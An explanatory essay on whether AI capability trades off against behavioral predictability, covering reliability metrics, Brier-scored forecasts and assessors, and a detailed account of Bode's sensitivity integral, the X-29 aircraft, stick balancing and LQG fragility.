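# Is There a Fundamental Tradeoff Between AI Capability and Behavioral Predictability?

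## What capability and predictability mean, and what a tradeoff between them would be

An AI system's capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can complete. Its behavioral predictability is how well an observer can say beforehand what it will do or whether it will succeed. A recurring question in AI safety is whether greater capability necessarily makes a system harder to predict. The question matters in practice because people increasingly give AI systems work in which failure has consequences. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a global study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, in which respondents raised unreliability more often than any other concern.

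Control engineering provides an example of a strict tradeoff. For some feedback systems, engineers can prove a "waterbed effect", in which reducing the system's sensitivity to disturbances at some frequencies raises it at others, whatever the design. Whether anything similar limits AI depends first on what "capability" and "predictability" mean, and "predictability" covers several properties, one of which can increase while another decreases.

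### Capability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a system's capabilities as the tasks it can perform and how well it can perform them under given conditions. Researchers usually measure capability as a success rate, which is the share of tasks in a fixed set (a benchmark) that the system completes.

Having a capability already requires some reliability. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", and they explain what trying could mean for a machine. They imagine a model that picks every word at random. It might give any answer that a good language model gives, since every string of words has some chance of coming out, but it is able to do very little. Harding and Sharadin also separate competence from performance.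 A better prompt can raise a model's score without changing what the model is able to do, so a success rate is only evidence of capability. The two sides of the supposed tradeoff therefore overlap a little by definition, because a model whose reliability at a task is below some level does not have that capability.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks help distinguish a loss of capability from a loss of reliability, which a single average pass rate would not separate. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a constructed example of a model that solves nine of ten tasks on all four attempts and never solves the tenth. If it drops to six tasks, still on every attempt, it has lost capability. If it instead solves each of the nine at least once but none of them on all four attempts, it has lost reliability. Its ceiling (the share of tasks it solves at least once)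 stays at 90%, while its floor (the share it solves every time) falls to zero.

### The senses of predictability

Someone who calls an AI system unpredictable may mean that it gives a different result when they run the same task again. That is a lack of consistency, and it takes no observer to define it. Or they may mean that small changes upset it: a reworded instruction, a database that returns its columns in a new order, a tool that times out. Robustness is the name for holding up under such changes. A system can be perfectly consistent without it, if it always handles "cancel my subscription" correctly and always mishandles "end my plan". (Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for safe behavior in a wide range of circumstances, deliberate attacks included. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out.)

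A forecast of whether the system will succeed at one particular task can come from a person, the system itself, or a separate program trained on the system's past results, which researchers call an assessor. When the system forecasts its own success, Rabanser and colleagues check both calibration, meaning agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate, and discrimination, meaning whether confidence is higher on the successes than on the failures. A system can have one without the other. For example, a code-reviewing agent that reports 70% confidence in every review and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which reviews to trust.

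Forecasts can also concern an average or a trend. The best-known examples use scaling laws, which relate a model's overall performance to its size, training data and computing power. Developers use these laws to estimate, before building a model, how well it will perform. Such a forecast can be accurate without identifying which questions the model will get wrong.

Last, predicting a system's behavior differs from predicting the outcome. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that assigns the same label to every input. Its behavior is easy to predict, but predicting its errors requires knowing the right labels, which means solving the original problem. The opposite case is a language model that writes marketing speeches. Its users want surprising text, so predicting the words would help them little, but they want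 to know beforehand that the speech will follow the outline, offend nobody and sell the product.

### Two agents and an observer

These senses can diverge widely. For example, agent A always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest. Agent B solves any task with probability 0.8, independently on each attempt. B has the higher success rate, but A's results are more consistent.

The usual way to grade probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. An observer who knows agent A's list of solvable tasks forecasts 1 for those and 0 for the others, and scores 0. For agent B nobody can do as well. If the true chance of success is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected score is

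$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the observer states the true probability, so the honest forecast gets the best expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". The first term is the same whatever the observer forecasts, and for agent B it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

Now suppose the observer knows only the two success rates. The best forecast for agent A is then 0.6 on every task, which scores 0.24. Although neither agent has changed, agent A is now the less predictable of the two.

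| Question | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| How often do two runs of the same task agree? | 100% | 68% |
| Best Brier score for an observer who knows each agent fully | 0 | 0.16 |
| Best Brier score for an observer who knows only the success rates | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Success rate over a known set of 1,000 tasks | 60% | 80%, give or take about 2.5 points |

Agent B's single results are hard to forecast, but its average is easy to forecast because independent successes and failures largely average out over a thousand tasks. The table has no row for actions because the description doesn't specify them. Agent A might reach its 60% through different actions each time.

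Improving agent B's success rate from 80% to 90% also makes it easier to forecast, because $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.16 to 0.09. At 100% it reaches zero. But an agent of the same kind that improves from 10% to 50% becomes harder to forecast, because $p(1-p)$ rises from 0.09 to 0.25. So a gain in capability can make outcomes more or less predictable, depending on where the success rate starts.

An agent that always succeeds is as capable as the tasks allow, and its outcomes are perfectly predictable, so high capability does not by definition rule out predictability. Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that reliability therefore needs no separate measurement. They grant that perfect accuracy brings consistency and calibration with it, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that new benchmarks keep getting harder. When agents succeed only some of the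 time, two with the same success rate can fail in quite different ways.

### The formal account

Zhou and colleagues turn this picture into a general definition. They call any measure of how good an outcome is, such as correctness or safety, its validity, $V$. AI research has mostly tried to raise expected validity. Predictability is a separate quantity: how well a predictor can anticipate $V$. In the simplest case, where the system keeps no memory between tasks, their definition of unpredictability comes, in simplified notation, to

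$$Q=\min_{f\in F_b}\ \operatorname{mean}\big[S(f(i,s,u),\,v)\big].$$

A user $u$ gives a task $i$ to a system $s$, and the outcome has validity $v$. The predictor $f$ assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes without seeing the system's output. $S$ is the penalty for its error, such as the Brier score, averaged over the whole mix of tasks, systems and users, and over the random variation in outcomes in each case. $Q$ is the mean penalty of the best predictor in a family $F_b$, where the budget $b$ limits the data, computing power or other resources that the predictor may use.

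$Q$ depends heavily on the family of predictors allowed, meaning what information a predictor may use and how complicated it may be. Zhou and colleagues imagine several self-driving cars that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys, so they have the same validity. One car's results depend on how winding the road is, and a simple curve fitted to that feature predicts them well. For another car, the predictor needs both the bends and the fog. Other cars fail in patterns that no simple function of road and weather captures. With unlimited computation, $Q$ falls to zero for any fully deterministic system, though finding the right predictor may be hopeless in practice. If a system is genuinely random, some error remains however much computation the predictor uses. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time keeps a Brier score of 0.21, by the same calculation that gave 0.16 for agent B.

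AI can seem to be getting less predictable because the systems have changed or because the observer has not kept up with them.

Zhou and colleagues see a tradeoff in choosing between systems. An agent that always fails has $Q=0$, the same as one that always succeeds, so ranking systems by predictability alone could put a useless one at the top. They therefore propose looking for a Pareto frontier, the set of designs that cannot be improved in one quality without losing some of the other. Their example comes from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents navigate simulated spaces to reach rewards. An entrant called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable, so neither was better on both counts, and a buyer who cares about safe operation might prefer Juohmaru. This comparison does not show that making Sparklemotion more predictable would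 have reduced its accuracy.

One way to combine capability and predictability is to let an assessor, which predicts whether a model will succeed at a task, reject some tasks. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores language models and assessors in pairs, measures how many tasks a pair can accept while keeping errors below a chosen limit. In its illustration, a system with 66% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.132 does worse than one with 50% accuracy and a score of 0.029, because the assessor predicts much more accurately when the weaker system will succeed. Zhou and colleagues report real results for versions of the language model GPT-3 that reformatted messy data. Rejecting the tasks to which an assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. A better assessor would avoid more failures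 or lose fewer correct answers, without any change to the model.

### Three claims of falling strength

"There is a tradeoff between capability and predictability" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be worthless for another.

The strongest version of the tradeoff claim is a conservation law, which says that some total stays fixed under every allowed design, so a reduction in one place must appear as an increase in another. Supporting it requires naming the total, proving that it is fixed, and showing that real AI systems meet the assumptions of the proof. A single allowed design that improves capability or predictability without reducing the other would refute it. The broadest form of the law already fails, because the agent that always succeeds and the agent that always fails have opposite success rates but the same $Q$, so success and outcome predictability can't trade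 off at a fixed rate across all conceivable agents. A law might still hold for a narrower class, such as agents with limited computing power, or for the predictability of actions.

A weaker claim is that there is a frontier at fixed resources. Any finite collection of designs will include some that no other design beats on both capability and predictability, so the existence of a frontier means little. There is a tradeoff only if the most capable design and the most predictable design are different. Experiments can support this claim by holding training data, computing power and the observer's resources constant, varying everything else, and finding that each gain in capability or predictability reduces the other. This support is provisional, because one design that does better on both with the same resources would show that the supposed frontier was too low. For example, lowering a language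 model's sampling temperature makes its choice of words less random, so users gain consistency and lose variety. But the curve produced by varying the temperature need not be the frontier, since a different way of training might beat every point on it. A proof covering a whole class of designs would be more conclusive. Extra resources can also move the frontier outward, so a real tradeoff at any given level of resources is compatible with systems that become more capable and more predictable every year.

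The weakest claim is that, among present systems, the more capable ones tend to be less predictable. Researchers can test this by measuring many systems on the same tasks with comparable observers, but the answer may depend on which sense of predictability they measure. Rabanser and colleagues found that, across 15 models, calibration and robustness generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Even a solid correlation between capability and unpredictability would not establish its cause, since developers may have worked harder on accuracy than on consistency.

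The choice of score can also create a correlation between capability and predictability. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that the scale of the Brier score depends on the success rate, which makes comparison across models awkward. In the GPT-3 results, accuracy rose from 52.4% for the smallest model to 68.9% for the largest, and the assessor's Brier score improved from 0.144 to 0.125. Nearly all of that improvement came from the higher success rate. A forecaster who knew only each model's average accuracy would also have improved, from about 0.249 to 0.214, and the assessor removed roughly 42% of that forecaster's error in both cases. The assessor was no better at predicting which tasks the larger model would fail.

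## What Bode's integral proves about feedback systems

Feedback control has a true conservation law, and real systems nearly meet its assumptions. Hendrik Bode published the basic result in a 1945 book on amplifier design, and James Freudenberg and Douglas Looze extended it to unstable systems in 1985. The law concerns robustness, one of several senses of predictability.

### Feedback, frequency and sensitivity

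A feedback loop measures a system's behavior, compares it with the desired behavior, and uses the difference to correct the system. For example, someone balancing a broomstick on their palm watches the stick tilt and moves their hand to catch it. Engineers call the stick the "plant" and the person the "controller".

Some disturbances are slow, like a gradual lean of the body, and some are fast, like a tremor. Any disturbance is a sum of pure oscillations at different frequencies. If the loop is linear (doubling the input doubles the response) and time-invariant (it responds the same way tomorrow as today), each oscillation passes through it separately, changing in size and timing but not in frequency. Engineers measure frequency, written $\omega$, in radians per second, and one cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s.

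Suppose an engineer cuts the loop at one point and feeds in an oscillation. It travels once around and comes back multiplied by the loop gain $L$. This is a complex number, whose magnitude gives the change in size and whose angle gives the shift in timing. The controller subtracts what comes back. So if a disturbance $d$ enters and an error $e$ remains, then $e = d - Le$, and the ratio of the two is the sensitivity function:

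$$S=\frac{e}{d}=\frac{1}{1+L}.$$

Feedback cuts a disturbance to a tenth of its size where $|S|$ is 0.1 and doubles it where $|S|$ is 2. Feedback can amplify a disturbance because a correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the same direction as the disturbance. If $L$ is exactly $-1$ at some frequency, $S$ is infinite and the loop can oscillate with no disturbance. The peak of $|S|$ therefore measures how close the loop comes to instability, and a loop with a high peak may fail if the real plant differs slightly from the engineer's model.

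Some plants are unstable without a controller. For example, a small tilt in an upright stick grows in proportion to $e^{pt}$, where $t$ is time and the growth rate $p$ is called an unstable pole. If the deviation oscillates as it grows, $p$ is complex and its real part is the growth rate. For a stick of length $\ell$ with all its weight at the top, $p=\sqrt{g/\ell}$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. The tilt of a one-metre stick doubles about every 0.22 seconds, and that of a 25-centimetre stick doubles in half that time.

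### The integral and its conditions

Bode's integral, in the form that covers unstable plants, is

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega=\pi\sum_i \operatorname{Re}(p_i).$$

The $p_i$ are the unstable poles of the open loop, and $j$ is the square root of $-1$. The logarithm is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If the open loop is stable, the right-hand side is zero, so the negative and positive areas cancel. If it is unstable, the amplification area must exceed the reduction area by a fixed amount. In the stable case, for example, cutting disturbances to a tenth over a band 1 rad/s wide creates a negative area of 2.3, which the loop could balance by amplifying disturbances by 26% over a band 10 rad/s wide.

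*Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control* (Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin, 1997) uses as an illustration a stable loop with $L=1.5/(1+s)^2$, where $s$ stands for $j\omega$. The loop shrinks very slow disturbances to 40% of their size, but amplifies those above about 1.3 rad/s by a factor of up to 1.17. Raising the gain tenfold, to $L=15/(1+s)^2$, shrinks slow disturbances to about 6% of their size but increases the peak amplification to 2.18. This is called the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

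The equation holds for every controller that meets these conditions:

- The loop is linear and time-invariant. (A learned controller usually isn't linear.)
- It has one input and one output. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, prove a version for several inputs and outputs, with the determinant of the sensitivity matrix in place of $S$.
- $L$ falls off faster than $1/\omega$ at high frequencies.
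- The closed loop is stable, meaning that the controller does its basic job.

The textbook proof integrates $\ln S$ around a large half-circle in the complex plane, but Emami-Naeini and de Roover give a more elementary argument. Write the loop gain as a ratio of two polynomials, $L=N/D$. Then $S=D/(D+N)$. The roots of $D$ are the poles $p_i$ of the open loop, stable ones included, and the roots of $D+N$ are the poles $c_i$ of the closed loop. So $|S|$ is a product of distances to the $p_i$ divided by a product of distances to the $c_i$. A standard integral turns the area under $\ln|S|$ into

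$$\frac{\pi}{2}\Big(\sum_i|\operatorname{Re}(p_i)|-\sum_i|\operatorname{Re}(c_i)|\Big).$$

The sum of a polynomial's roots depends only on its two highest coefficients. If $L$ falls off faster than $1/\omega$, the degree of $N$ is at least two lower than that of $D$, so adding $N$ to $D$ doesn't change those coefficients. The controller can therefore move the poles without changing their sum. Because the closed loop is stable, every $c_i$ has a negative real part. If the open loop is stable too, the two sums of absolute values are equal and the area is zero. Each unstable open-loop pole adds twice its real part to the difference between the sums, and multiplying that difference by $\pi/2$ gives the right-hand side of Bode's integral.

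### Why a fixed area need not mean a high peak

Bode's integral fixes the net area under the log-sensitivity curve, but not how that area is distributed across frequencies. An unstable pole at 6 rad/s creates a surplus of $6\pi$, or about 18.8. Spread evenly over a million radians per second, that surplus would amplify disturbances by about 0.002%, too little to notice. Mathematically, then, a designer could have strong disturbance rejection at low frequencies and almost no amplification elsewhere.

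In the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, the control engineer Gunter Stein (1989) called the integrated log sensitivity "dirt" and compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt from place to place but never gets rid of any. The printed version (Stein, 2003) explains why real designs can't spread the dirt in a very thin layer. To keep $|S|$ just above 1 over a huge frequency range, $L$ would have to follow a precise path in the complex plane throughout that range. Physical systems don't behave so precisely at high frequencies. Structures flex, sensors lag, computers sample at limited rates, and models leave things out.

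The available bandwidth, $\Omega_a$, is the highest frequency at which the loop still behaves as designed. Beyond it, the designer can ensure only that $L$ dies away quickly, which keeps $|S|$ close to 1 and adds little area. Seron and colleagues show that if $|L|$ stays below $\delta(\omega_c/\omega)^{1+k}$ at all frequencies above $\omega_c$, with $\delta$ less than one half and $k$ positive, the area above $\omega_c$ is at most $3\delta\omega_c/2k$ in magnitude. Nearly all the reduction and amplification must then fit into a finite range, and the narrower that range, the taller a fixed area must be.

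Digital controllers work over a finite range of frequencies, because a computer that samples at regular intervals can't distinguish frequencies above half its sampling rate (the Nyquist frequency) from lower ones. In a companion paper on such systems, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) derive an integral that stops at this limit, so the surplus can't spread over an infinite range.

### The X-29

Stein's main example was the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992. Its designers deliberately made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds, because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down to balance the wings, which reduces lift and adds weight. But the point where lift acts moves as an aircraft crosses the speed of sound, so the X-29 was severely unstable in subsonic flight, with an unstable pole of up to 6 rad/s. Stein compared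 flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick.

To estimate how robust any controller could be, Stein assumed a simple shape for $|S|$. It rises in proportion to frequency up to $\Omega_1$, roughly the highest frequency at which the aircraft should perform well. It then stays flat at its peak $M$ up to $\Omega_a$, and equals 1 beyond. The flat stretch keeps the peak as low as the area permits. Putting this shape into Bode's integral gives

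$$\Omega_1(\ln M-1)+(\Omega_a-\Omega_1)\ln M=\pi p,$$

and solving for the peak gives

$$M=\exp\!\left(\frac{\pi p+\Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\right).$$

For the X-29, Stein took $p=6$, $\Omega_1=3$ and $\Omega_a=40$ rad/s, which makes the peak about 1.73.

Military specifications required a gain margin of 6 decibels and a phase margin of 45 degrees. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can change before the loop becomes unstable, and 6 decibels is about a factor of two. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, in degrees of a cycle. A low enough sensitivity peak guarantees both margins. Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* gives the thresholds as about 2.00 for the gain margin (against increases in gain) and 1.31 for the phase margin.

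| Case | Peak of $\lvert S\rvert$ | Guaranteed tolerance for higher gain | Guaranteed phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-29 ($p=6$, $\Omega_a=40$) | 1.73 | factor of 2.4 | 34° |
| Twice the bandwidth ($\Omega_a=80$) | 1.31 | factor of 4.2 | 44.7° |
| Neutral airframe ($p=0$, $\Omega_a=40$) | 1.08 | factor of 14 | 55° |

The X-29 meets the gain requirement but is not guaranteed to meet the phase requirement. Even doubling the bandwidth would leave it a fraction of a degree short. A neutrally stable aircraft with the same hardware would have met both requirements comfortably.

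These are guaranteed minimums, and a particular controller can do better than its peak implies. Stein therefore also worked out a realizable loop close to his idealized shape, and the best phase margin he could get was 35 degrees. Several design teams had tried modern optimization methods, but none found a controller that met the specification. The aircraft flew only after its engineers obtained an exemption. Stein's rule of thumb was that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, and for the X-29 it was less than seven times.

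### How well the calculation predicts real margins

Grauer, an engineer at NASA, rechecked this example with detailed models of the X-29 before applying the method to a newer aircraft. For one model with an unstable pole of 3.0517 rad/s, he calculated the area under $\ln|S|$ for three versions of the loop: a basic one, one with lag from sensors and filters added, and one with a compensating element that partly offsets lag. The peak rose with the added lag and fell with the compensating element, but the area was 9.5872 every time, which is $3.0517\pi$, as Bode's integral predicts.

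Stein's estimate of the available bandwidth, 40 rad/s, was less well supported. He chose it because he thought the fuselage began to bend at about that frequency and the flight computer could not pass faster signals faithfully. Grauer found that the bending began at about 70 rad/s and that the computer was fast enough. Stein's figure was about right, but the limit came from the interaction between the control law and a slow actuator (the hydraulic device that moves the control surfaces), whose own limit was about 20 rad/s. The effective bandwidth was about 25, 16 and 40 rad/s in the three versions of the loop.

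In Grauer's models, the controller substantially changed the available bandwidth, which undercuts Stein's claim that it is a property of the hardware that no controller can change. An engineer working early in the project would probably have used the actuator's 20 rad/s as the available bandwidth. With Stein's other numbers, that gives a peak of about 3.0, a forecast that is far too pessimistic. However, across the six flight models Grauer examined, the X-29 was on the whole less robust than Stein's curves implied.

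The newer aircraft was the X-59, which NASA and Lockheed Martin designed to make a quieter sonic boom. At worst it is about half as unstable as the X-29, with a pole of 3.1 rad/s, but its structure starts to flex at about 33 rad/s, less than half the X-29's frequency. That leaves little room for the compensation that had helped the X-29. Grauer compared the peaks in detailed models with those from Stein's formula at 203 flight conditions. The formula was too optimistic when he estimated the bandwidth from the hardware. When he instead fitted two versions of Stein's shape to a single flight condition, one gave an available bandwidth of 15.7 rad/s and the other 31.1 rad/s. Yet the margins he computed directly from the models were acceptable. He concluded that the method helps explain what limits a design but is too imprecise to set the limits.

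The theorem fixes the conserved total exactly, but the peak that engineers care about also depends on the frequency range available to them. The theorem doesn't determine that range, and even experts with access to the aircraft's documentation disagreed about where the figure for it came from.

### Instability, delay and poor sensing

Stick balancing shows how other features of a loop tighten the limit. Stein estimated that people can control a stick at frequencies up to about 10 to 15 rad/s. The lowest $|S|$ they can maintain over that whole range is $\exp(\pi p/\Omega_a)$. At 12 rad/s, that is about 2.3 for a one-metre stick and 8.3 for a 15-centimetre one. With sensitivity that high, a tiny error in the hand's movement is enough to lose the stick.

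Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, add delay and the balancer's point of gaze. They study a companion to $S$, the function $T=1-S$, which is the factor by which errors in what the person sees end up moving the stick. For a stick of effective length $\ell$ (two-thirds of the real length if the stick is uniform), they prove that the peak of $|T|$ is at least

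$$e^{\tau p}\left|\frac{p+q}{p-q}\right|.$$

The delay between seeing and moving is $\tau$. The second factor applies only when the person looks at a point below the effective length. In that case $q=\sqrt{g/(\ell-\ell_0)}$, where $\ell_0$ is the height of that point. The stick can then move in a way that leaves the point the person is watching still. If $q$ is close to $p$, the person sees almost none of the movement that most needs correcting.

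With Leong and Doyle's values for the mass of the arm and the stick, the formula gives these lower bounds:

| Effective length | Where the person looks | Delay | Smallest possible peak of $\lvert T\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | at the effective length | 0.2 s | 1.9 |
| 1 m | at the effective length | 0.3 s | 2.6 |
| 1 m | at the effective length | 0.5 s | 4.9 |
| 0.5 m | at the effective length | 0.3 s | 3.9 |
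| 1 m | halfway up | 0.3 s | 15.8 |

Balancing a long stick while looking at its midpoint is much harder than balancing a stick half as long. Readers can try this with an extendable pointer and a cap whose brim hides the pointer's top. Weight hardly matters by comparison. Leong and Doyle calculate that a 20-kilogram gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick, although it is tiring to hold.

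Delay doesn't change the total area under $\ln|S|$, as Seron and colleagues show, but it raises the corresponding total for $T$. In practice, delay also reduces the bandwidth into which the area under $\ln|S|$ must fit.

A blind spot of this kind, which engineers call a right-half-plane zero, is worse because it adds a second integral constraint on $\ln|S|$, one that gives less and less weight to higher frequencies. The total weight is finite, so the designer can't spread amplification thinly over an endless range, even with perfect hardware. Bruce Francis and George Zames proved in 1984 that for such a plant, making $|S|$ arbitrarily small over any band of frequencies makes it arbitrarily large elsewhere. This form of the waterbed effect doesn't depend on an estimate of available bandwidth.

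### What relaxes the limit

In Stein's formula, a larger $\Omega_a$ or a smaller $p$ relaxes the limit. Faster actuators and stiffer structures raise $\Omega_a but add expense or weight. A smaller $p$ means a more stable aircraft, and a more stable X-29 would have needed the tail that its designers wanted to avoid. A designer can also ask for less by lowering $\Omega_1$, but this would have helped the X-29 little, because $\pi p$ was more than six times as large as $\Omega_1$.

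Better sensors can help much more. Seron and colleagues consider estimating a balanced pendulum's angle when the only measurement is the position of the cart beneath it. Whatever estimation method the designer chooses, the sensitivity of the estimate peaks at 40 decibels (a factor of 100) or more. A sensor that measures the angle directly removes this limitation.

The other way out is to break one of the theorem's conditions, most easily the requirement that $L$ fall off faster than $1/\omega$. The loop $L=K/(s+1)$ breaks this requirement and reduces disturbances at every frequency for any positive $K$. But real loops contain additional lags, and Seron and colleagues show that if even a short delay affects everything that passes around such a loop, the total returns to Bode's value.

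*The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (Muramatsu, 2026) analyses a more practical way around the theorem. In many machines, some disturbances nearly repeat, such as the ripple in a motor's torque. A disturbance observer estimates the disturbance and subtracts it, and Muramatsu's version does this using stored signals from earlier cycles. Time delays in its loop put it outside the usual form of the theorem. Muramatsu proves that the total for this loop is negative and falls further as the observer suppresses wider bands around the repeating frequencies. In one comparison, widening each band from 0.1 to 0.25 rad/s on either side lowered the total from −51 to −157.

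The delays are less of a loophole than they seem. Muramatsu's total matches what the older formula gives for a loop that falls off only as fast as $1/\omega$, and his controller keeps an undelayed path beside the delayed ones. A negative total also doesn't prevent amplification at particular frequencies, which returned when Muramatsu chose the filter settings badly. To avoid it below the Nyquist frequency, the designer must keep the angle of $L$ within 90 degrees of zero, so that $|1+L|$ is at least 1 and $|S|$ can't exceed 1. His proof also assumes a plant whose nominal model is stable, so it doesn't show that delays can offset what an unstable pole adds to the total.

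Other departures from the assumptions make matters worse. Real actuators have limits, so a real loop is linear only for small signals. Stein points out that no controller of limited strength can stabilize an unstable linear plant from every starting point. When he simulated the X-29 with limits on how fast its control surfaces could move, the aircraft responded as expected to small commands, but a command slightly larger than the actuators could follow sent it out of control.

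### Doyle's counterexample

In 1978 John Doyle published a result about optimal controllers that people often mention alongside Bode's. A controller is optimal here if it has the lowest average penalty, which the designer defines as the sum of squared deviations from the target and squared control effort.

If the controller can observe the plant's full state exactly, the result is called a linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. In continuous time, an LQR loop is guaranteed to stay stable if its gain falls by up to half or rises without limit, and to have at least 60 degrees of phase margin. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) relies on this guarantee at every flight condition of its aircraft design. The guarantee follows from the inequality $|1+L|\geq 1$, which means that $|S|$ never exceeds 1. Bode's integral rules this out if $L$ falls off faster than $1/\omega$,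 so $L$ can't fall off that fast in an ideal LQR loop, although it eventually must in a physical one.

Usually the controller has only noisy measurements and must estimate the state from them. The optimal controller is then called linear quadratic Gaussian, or LQG, and Doyle showed that its stability margins can be arbitrarily small. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a numerical version of his example. The plant has two unstable poles, and the optimal controller stabilizes it with a phase margin of 0.07 degrees. The system becomes unstable if the loop gain is 0.07% higher or 2% lower than in the model.

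Bode's integral applies to every controller that stabilizes a given plant, whereas Doyle's example shows only that one method of choosing controllers, LQG, sometimes produces a fragile one. A different controller for the same plant might be much more robust, and engineers have methods, such as loop transfer recovery, for finding one. According to the same 2018 paper, LQG controllers can have poor margins even for stable plants without right-half-plane zeros, for which Bode's integral is zero.

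The lack of a general guarantee also doesn't make every LQG controller fragile. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) derives how much model error a given LQG controller can tolerate, and the amount varies from one problem to another. The contrast with LQR has exceptions too. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) gives an example in which a controller that acts in discrete steps has an arbitrarily small margin even though it observes the full state.

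Ben Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, attributes the fragility to the optimization itself. A designer who minimizes only a stated cost gets a system that is low in that cost but fragile, so anything else that matters has to go into the cost or the constraints. By definition, no other controller has a lower stated cost than the LQG controller. Where the LQG controller is fragile, a more robust one will generally have a higher cost, which is a tradeoff of the frontier kind. Doyle's example does not determine how much higher, and for some plants the increase needed for a comfortable stability margin may be very small.

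## Whether the control theorem applies to systems that learn

The waterbed effect applies to a robot that learns to balance a stick and to a neural network that flies an aircraft. Bode's integral assumes a linear controller, and neural networks are not linear, but information theory gives a version of the limit that requires only a causal controller, meaning one that can't respond to a disturbance before it arrives. Every controller that anyone can build is causal. However, most of the limit's conditions have no counterpart in AI systems that classify images, write text or do office work.

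### A limit for any causal controller

The information-theoretic version measures disturbances by their entropy. The differential entropy $h(x)$ of a random quantity $x$ measures, in bits, how widely its values spread, and doubling the spread adds one bit. The conditional entropy $h(x\mid y)$ is the average entropy of $x$ that remains after learning $y$.

Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, consider a loop that runs in discrete steps. At step $k$, the controller's output $z_k$ and a disturbance $d_k$ add up to $e_k=z_k+d_k$, which drives the plant. The core of their proof is short:

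1. A causal controller can use only the past, so $z_k$ depends only on earlier disturbances and the starting state.
2. For someone who knows that past, $z_k$ is a fixed number. Adding a fixed number to $d_k$ shifts its possible values without narrowing their spread, so $e_k$ is exactly as uncertain as $d_k$.
3. For someone who doesn't know the past, $e_k$ is at least as uncertain as that. So $h(e_k)\geq h(d_k\mid d_0,\dots,d_{k-1})$.

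An unstable linear plant adds a second term, because a controller that stabilizes it must keep making corrections that depend on the initial deviation. These corrections carry information about the starting state, which adds at least $\sum_i\log_2|\lambda_i|$ bits to the entropy of $e_k$ in the long run. Each $\lambda_i$ is an unstable pole in discrete time, and its magnitude is the factor by which a deviation grows in one step. If the disturbances are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with standard deviation $\sigma$ and have no pattern over time, the bound becomes

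$$\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}(e_k^2)}\;\geq\;\sigma\prod_i|\lambda_i|.$$

For a one-metre stick and a controller that acts 50 times a second, $\lambda$ is about 1.065. No controller, learned or otherwise, can bring the typical size of $e$ below 1.065 times that of the disturbance.

In *Feedback Control in the Presence of Noisy Channels*, Martins and Dahleh (2008) interpret the entropy result as a conservation law. Causal feedback can't reduce the total randomness that disturbances bring into the loop, only move it to other times or frequencies.

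If the statistics of the error settle down over time, the law takes a form close to Bode's. Let $S(\omega)$ be the square root of the ratio between the error's power and the disturbance's power at each frequency, with $\omega$ now in radians per step. For Gaussian disturbances, Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007), in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, prove that

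$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\log_2 S(\omega)\,d\omega\;\geq\;\sum_i\log_2|\lambda_i|-C.$$

$C$ is the capacity, in bits per step, of any channel that gives the controller advance notice of disturbances, such as a sensor that detects gusts before they reach an aircraft. Without such a channel, $C$ is zero and the right-hand side is Bode's total for discrete time. Bode's equality has become an inequality, so a nonlinear controller may have a larger total than a linear one but never a smaller one. Advance notice lowers the minimum total, and Martins and colleagues give an example that reaches it exactly.

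The amount of information the feedback path can carry also limits control. Martins and Dahleh (2005), in *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback*, show that stabilizing the plant requires at least $\sum_i\log_2|\lambda_i|$ bits per step, and only information beyond that can reduce disturbances. In continuous time, an unstable pole $p$ requires $p/\ln 2$ bits per second, which is about 4.5 for the one-metre stick and 8.7 for the X-29 at its most unstable.

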